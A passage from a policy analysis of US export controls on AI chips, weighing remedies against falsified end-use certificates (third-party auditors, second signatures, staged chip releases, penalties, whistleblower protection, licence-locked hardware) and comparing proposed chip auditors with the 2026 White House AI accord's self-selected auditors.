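Refusing whole countries the most powerful chips removes the need for certificates, and with it the risk of false ones. Where access stays conditional, nine remedies could make certificates harder to game. Most of them block only some of the six gaming methods described earlier.

| Remedy | Mainly blocks | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors whom a third party assigns and pays, with random re-checks | Choosing the evidence, not looking | Redefinition and exceptions |
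| A second signature from a body that gains nothing from release | Redefinition and exceptions | Staging, if both signers rely on the same evidence |
| Access that stops unless someone renews it | Relying on an old certificate | Compliance for renewal day only |
| A waiver separate from the certificate | Redefinition by officials who want release | Routine waivers |
| Published evidence with a classified annex | Choosing the evidence, redefinition | Staging |
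| Personal and corporate liability | Outright lies | Not looking, where the law excuses ignorance |
| Protected whistleblowing | Staging, not looking | Schemes that few employees know about |
| Release in stages | No particular method, but it limits the damage | Breaches after the last batch |
| Hardware that needs a renewed licence to run | Relying on an old certificate, later diversion | False statements about tenants |

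### Auditors and second signatures

BIS could copy the Gujarat experiment, which made false passes much rarer. BIS would draw an auditor at random for the site in the running example, and a different auditor would recount a random sample of sites soon afterwards. The operator would pay a fixed fee into a fund. Unless Congress changed the law, a private body might have to run the fund because of the ban on licence fees.

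The fee could be small. In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Onni Aarne and Grunewald estimate that about 70 inspections a month per million AI chips would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months, if auditors visit larger sites more often. They put the cost at about $2.5 million a year per million chips. The site in the running example would get about eight visits a year for $25,000, far less than the $40 million the supplier hopes to earn. But at about $3,000 a visit, the fee might pay a local auditor to count servers for a day but not to find out who owns the tenants.

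Outsiders may also know too little to notice a problem. *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution* (Palmarozzo, 2023) compared four ways of sourcing factory auditors at a global clothing brand and found that in-house auditors recorded more violations. However, those auditors worked for the brand that bought the clothes, not for the factories they inspected. The nearest equivalent for chips would be a permanent staff of inspectors at BIS, who could learn the business without depending on operators for their income.

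A second signature helps most if the second signer collects its own evidence. The lenient certifier described earlier signs 92 applications in 100, of which 60 are good. Suppose a second body investigates those 92 independently and signs 90 per cent of the good ones and 10 per cent of the bad. It signs 54 good applications and about 3 bad ones, so about 94 per cent of the applications with both signatures are good. If the second body only rereads the first signer's file, that share may stay close to the 65 per cent for the first signature alone. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) warns auditors that end-use certificates and letters of assurance are essentially "self-representations" and need corroboration.

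Requiring a second body's approval slows the decision and loses six good applications in 60. A body that doesn't benefit from release loses nothing by refusing, so it may turn down every difficult case. A deadline and a duty to give written reasons would limit this, especially if applicants could reply with new evidence. A missed deadline should not count as approval, because an understaffed second body would then approve most applications by default.

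### Expiry, waivers and published evidence

An expiry date works best where the supplier can still cut off access, but if the date is fixed, the operator knows when to comply. If restricted tenants exceed the limit on half the days of the year but always leave before the announced inspection, the inspector will never find them. Four unannounced visits on random days would have a 94 per cent chance (1 − 0.5⁴) of catching them at least once, provided that each visit would reveal a breach in progress.

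Automatic expiry can cut off innocent customers because someone else's paperwork is late. Officials who fear this may renew certificates without checking compliance, and renewal of the El Salvador certificates did become routine. Officials would find it easier to refuse renewal if an operator with a lapsed certificate could keep its existing tenants but could not add new ones or receive more chips.

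In the running example, a separate waiver might read, "Restricted companies are using 3,000 chips at this site, but release serves the national interest." To keep waivers from becoming routine, as they did with aid to Egypt, a rule could limit each one to a single batch of chips and require a more senior signature than the certificate does. A waiver could offend an ally, as with Mexico, but a false certificate that later becomes public may also offend the ally and mislead everyone else.

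Publishing evidence lets rivals, journalists and researchers look for errors. The public part of a certificate could state the definitions used, the date of the count and the number of chips that restricted companies were using. A classified annex could hold the tenants' names and any intelligence sources. Certifiers should also publish their method before they see the results. If a release rule had named METR's standard method in advance, nobody could have chosen afterwards between estimates of 11 hours and 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol.

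Sometimes the rules are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether a model passed a hard test or an easy one. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported in August that smaller AI companies were unhappy about the secrecy.

Companies object that publication reveals their customers and teaches evaders what inspectors look for. The confidential annex keeps customers' identities private, and BIS can publish where it has looked without saying where it will look next. Certifiers may also move awkward facts into the annex, which is a harder problem, so the second signer should read both parts and state whether the public summary is misleading.

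### Penalties and people who talk

The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026) puts the maximum civil penalty for an export violation at about $374,000. It quotes David Peters, who runs enforcement at BIS, as saying that companies too often treat the bureau's penalties as "a mere cost of doing business". A fine of that size would be less than 1 per cent of the $40 million the supplier gains in the running example.

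The export-control statute also allows a fine of twice the value of the transaction if that is higher. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, the 10,000 chips cost $300 million, so the fine could reach $600 million, or 15 times the supplier's gain. Even that may be too little. In the signing model, if outsiders expose one false certificate in ten, the supplier signs whenever it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the site is within the limit. The threshold would rise to 90 per cent only if outsiders exposed two false certificates in three.

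Some companies have paid large penalties. BIS announced that the chipmaking equipment company Applied Materials and its Korean subsidiary had agreed to pay about $252 million, the bureau's second-highest penalty, for sending machines through Korea to a Chinese company on the Entity List. A chip-design software company faced a $95 million penalty and $45 million in forfeitures, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. BIS also wants Congress to extend the time limit for bringing cases from five years to ten. That would help with hidden ownership, which may take years to emerge.

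If a named executive has to sign the certificate, prosecutors know whom to question, and a court can punish that person for a deliberate lie. A corporate fine falls on shareholders, while the manager who closed the sale may have collected a bonus and left. But honest executives may refuse to sign or insist on vaguer wording. To reduce that risk, a rule can prescribe the wording and protect anyone who follows and records a set list of checks, as BIS proposed in 2004. The checks would need to be demanding, or the rule would protect people who avoided looking for problems.

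Whistleblowers can make cheating more likely to be exposed, which larger fines alone don't do. A technician who puts labels on dummy servers, for example, knows they are dummies and could report it. Koopmanschap and Barten found whistleblower protection in five of the eight proposals for international AI agreements they compared. They also note that smaller facilities employ fewer people and leave fewer traces, so whistleblowing works better for a large data centre than for a few hidden racks.

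Inspectors can make it easier for workers to talk. *Checking Boxes, Cheating Workers*, a critique of commercial factory audits from the advocacy group Partners for Dignity & Rights, relies heavily on investigations by the Worker Rights Consortium. The consortium interviews workers away from the factory, and neither suppliers nor brands pay for its investigations. A data-centre technician is also more likely to mention a hidden tenant when no manager is present.

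A reward for reporting violations might also help. One per cent of the Applied Materials penalty, for example, would be about $2.5 million. Rewards attract false accusations that take time to investigate, so BIS could pay only after confirming the evidence and collecting a fine. Foreign staff are harder to protect because an American agency can't stop a foreign employer from dismissing them, though it can refuse that employer's next licence.

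### Releasing the 10,000 chips in five batches

Suppose BIS releases 10,000 chips in five batches of 2,000 and checks each batch before it releases the next. One false certificate then puts 2,000 chips at risk instead of all 10,000. An operator caught at the first check also loses the other 8,000, which gives it a reason to comply that it wouldn't have if all the chips arrived at once.

This protection depends on how likely the checks are to detect cheating. If an operator cheats from the start and each check has an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, the operator receives about 2,500 chips on average before BIS stops the deliveries. If the chance is only 10 per cent, the operator receives about 8,200.

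Starting the chips in batches delays the operator. The table is based on the assumption that the operator could otherwise have started all 10,000 chips at once and rented them out continuously at $2 an hour each. The last column compares the first batch with the earlier example of a 30-day training run on 10,000 H100s.

| Time between batches | Average delay per chip | Rent forgone | Share of the training run possible on the first batch before its check ends |
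|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 4 weeks | $13 million | 9% |
| 8 weeks | 16 weeks | $54 million | 37% |
| 13 weeks | 26 weeks | $87 million | 61% |

With eight weeks between batches, the last one arrives 32 weeks late. The delay hurts the operator less if it would have installed the chips in phases anyway or can pay for each batch when it arrives. Shorter intervals reduce both the delay and the computing power available to a cheat, but give inspectors less time to trace the tenants. Honest operators may also be wrongly accused. If each of the four checks that each hold back a batch has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 19 per cent.

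BIS could cut the first batch to 757 H100s. The site would stay within the limit even if a restricted company rented all of them, so BIS could examine the operator's records at little risk. The last batch is more difficult because an operator can comply through four checks and bring in restricted tenants once the fifth batch has arrived, when BIS can withhold only future orders.

The supplier shouldn't carry out these checks. After the first batch, it still expects to earn $32 million from the other four, so finding a breach would be very expensive for it.

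Some lawful customers need all 10,000 chips together for one training run and can't begin with 2,000. But a site built for such runs is also where a false certificate could do the most harm. BIS could still require delivery in batches but assign more inspectors to shorten the intervals between them. This would reduce the customer's delay but require BIS to spend more on inspections.

### Chips that stop without a licence

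A chip that needs a renewed licence to run would let a supplier withdraw computing power after delivery. In a design that Ansari describes, small security circuits each control part of the logic that the chip needs to work. Each circuit generates a random number, and the licensing authority signs a licence that includes this number and allows a set amount of calculation. The circuit checks the signature against a key built into the chip. Because the next request uses a new number, the operator can't reuse an old licence.

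If each licence covered 90 days of normal use, one false certificate would unlock about 5 per cent of the computing a chip does in a five-year life. The chip could receive each licence from the authority offline. Koopmanschap and Barten found this idea in three of their eight proposals and note that it reduces the need for inspectors.

But the licence doesn't reveal who rents the chip. An authority that believes a false statement about the tenants will renew the licence on time. Someone could also steal the signing key or tamper with the circuits. An alternative design puts the controls in one processor inside a protective enclosure. Ansari considers that easier to harden, but it creates a single point of failure. Nobody has published how much it would slow the chip.

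Foreign buyers have good reason to object, since in a trade dispute Washington could use the licence to shut down computers that a hospital depends on. A treaty could limit the grounds for refusing a licence, or the chip could require signatures from several countries. Neither protection would fully reassure a government that distrusts all the signatories, which might buy chips elsewhere. Ansari argues for hardware that shows signs of tampering, because no design is likely to resist every state. Inspectors would still need to visit, and the necessary chips are years away.

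### Who hires the auditor now

In December 2026 the existing and proposed arrangements differ most in who chooses the auditor and what follows a bad finding.

| | Export auditors (proposed) | White House Accord (signed, voluntary) |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects | The importer, from firms that BIS has accredited | The AI company |
| Who pays | The importer | The AI company |
| Access | Random visits and other checks under a plan that BIS approves | The text promises independent assessments but sets no minimum access |
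| After a bad finding | The auditor reports evidence of a violation to BIS | The company's board committee sees that someone fixes the problem |

Aarne and Grunewald would let accounting firms, testing companies and chip manufacturers apply for accreditation as auditors. BIS could penalise an auditor that failed to carry out its approved plan. This would help deter auditors from inventing visits, but an auditor could follow a weak plan exactly and still miss violations. A manufacturer that audited its own customers would also have a stake in the result. The proposal would be stronger if BIS assigned the auditor, which would not change the number of inspections.

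BIS could require audits as a licence condition, or exempt exporters from the licence if an approved auditor monitors the chips. The exemption would reduce delays, but it would remove a check by BIS while making an auditor paid by its client more important. The researchers estimate, with high uncertainty, that the programme would need 6 to 14 full-time staff at BIS.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 covers AI developers. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists its signatories as the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI, and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as a single page with four layers: internal controls, an internal team to test them, an external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an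 independent board committee.

Under the White House AI accord, an external auditor is to assess whether a company's controls "are operating as intended" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). The company decides what its controls are intended to do, so modest controls that work could earn a clean report. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method.

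On 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, as The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports. Each will only "aim" to have its board committee meet by 31 January. A company may therefore choose its auditor a month before it has to settle the standards that the auditor will examine.

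A federal task force adds some pressure. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force told AI laboratories to disclose incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The task force's report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due in February 2027. According to the Accord, it may make sense to turn the Accord's steps into law. A bad audit would then have consequences outside the company.

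Illinois's SB 315 takes that route by requiring annual independent audits of large AI developers from 2028. A yearly audit can check whether a company keeps its security promises, but it could come after a model has already been released and replaced. OpenAI, for example, planned three frontier releases between June and October 2026. If developers hire their own auditors, as the Gujarat factories did, the legally required audits will have the same weakness.

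California's AB 1405 would make auditors enrol with a state agency and give the public a way to report their misconduct. This would make misconduct riskier for them but wouldn't by itself stop a developer from choosing a lenient firm. An early version of another California bill, SB 813, would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and given certified developers a defence in some lawsuits. That defence would make a certificate more valuable, and competing bodies might then attract customers by being lenient, as credit rating agencies did. The threat of losing the designation would restrain them only if the attorney general examined their failures.

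Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to place outside evaluators inside their laboratories. Evaluators who can read internal messages and watch training runs could notice things that METR and UK AISI could not test from outside. But they would depend on the company for access, which it could end because the pledge is voluntary. The pledge will be much more useful if someone else selects and pays the evaluators, if they can publish without the company's approval, and if the company must delay a release while they investigate a serious problem.

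### When strictness backfires

Strict certification can reduce a government's influence, because a buyer that loses access to American chips may turn to another supplier. BIS then loses the right to inspect and can no longer threaten to withhold the next shipment. This risk is a good reason to release chips in batches, grant limited waivers and impose partial penalties, but not to issue a false certificate. A buyer that sees officials sign regardless of compliance has little reason to fear losing access.

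Inspectors are scarce. Aarne and Grunewald report that BIS has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia and carries out about 1,500 end-use checks a year across all controlled products. Four staged checks at each of 400 data centres would add 1,600. *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight* (Salehi, 2026) reports that a Commerce Department audit found BIS wasn't consistently verifying where controlled exports to China ended up. If Congress requires more visits without paying for them, officers will probably shorten each visit, and the certificates will look better supported than they are.

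Stricter certificates also slow down only the buyers who apply for licences. The Center for a New American Security, a research institute, estimates that smugglers probably took more than 100,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024. BIS would gain little by assigning all its officers to check honest applicants' paperwork while resellers moved chips without applying for licences.

Private auditors can relieve the shortage, but they may come to depend on the companies they audit. At $2.50 a chip, auditing all 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world would bring in only about $50 million a year. A large accounting firm could earn more than that from one technology company's tax and consulting work, so it would lose more by offending that client than by losing its BIS accreditation. A specialist firm might depend on a few data-centre operators for nearly all its income.

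BIS could bar auditors from selling other services to the companies they inspect, rotate them between sites and limit how much of their income comes from one client. It could also require each auditor to post a bond, which the auditor would lose for filing a false report. A bond of $5 million would be 200 times the yearly fee for the site in the running example. Few small firms could afford that without insurance, and an insurer would want to inspect an auditor's work before covering the firm.
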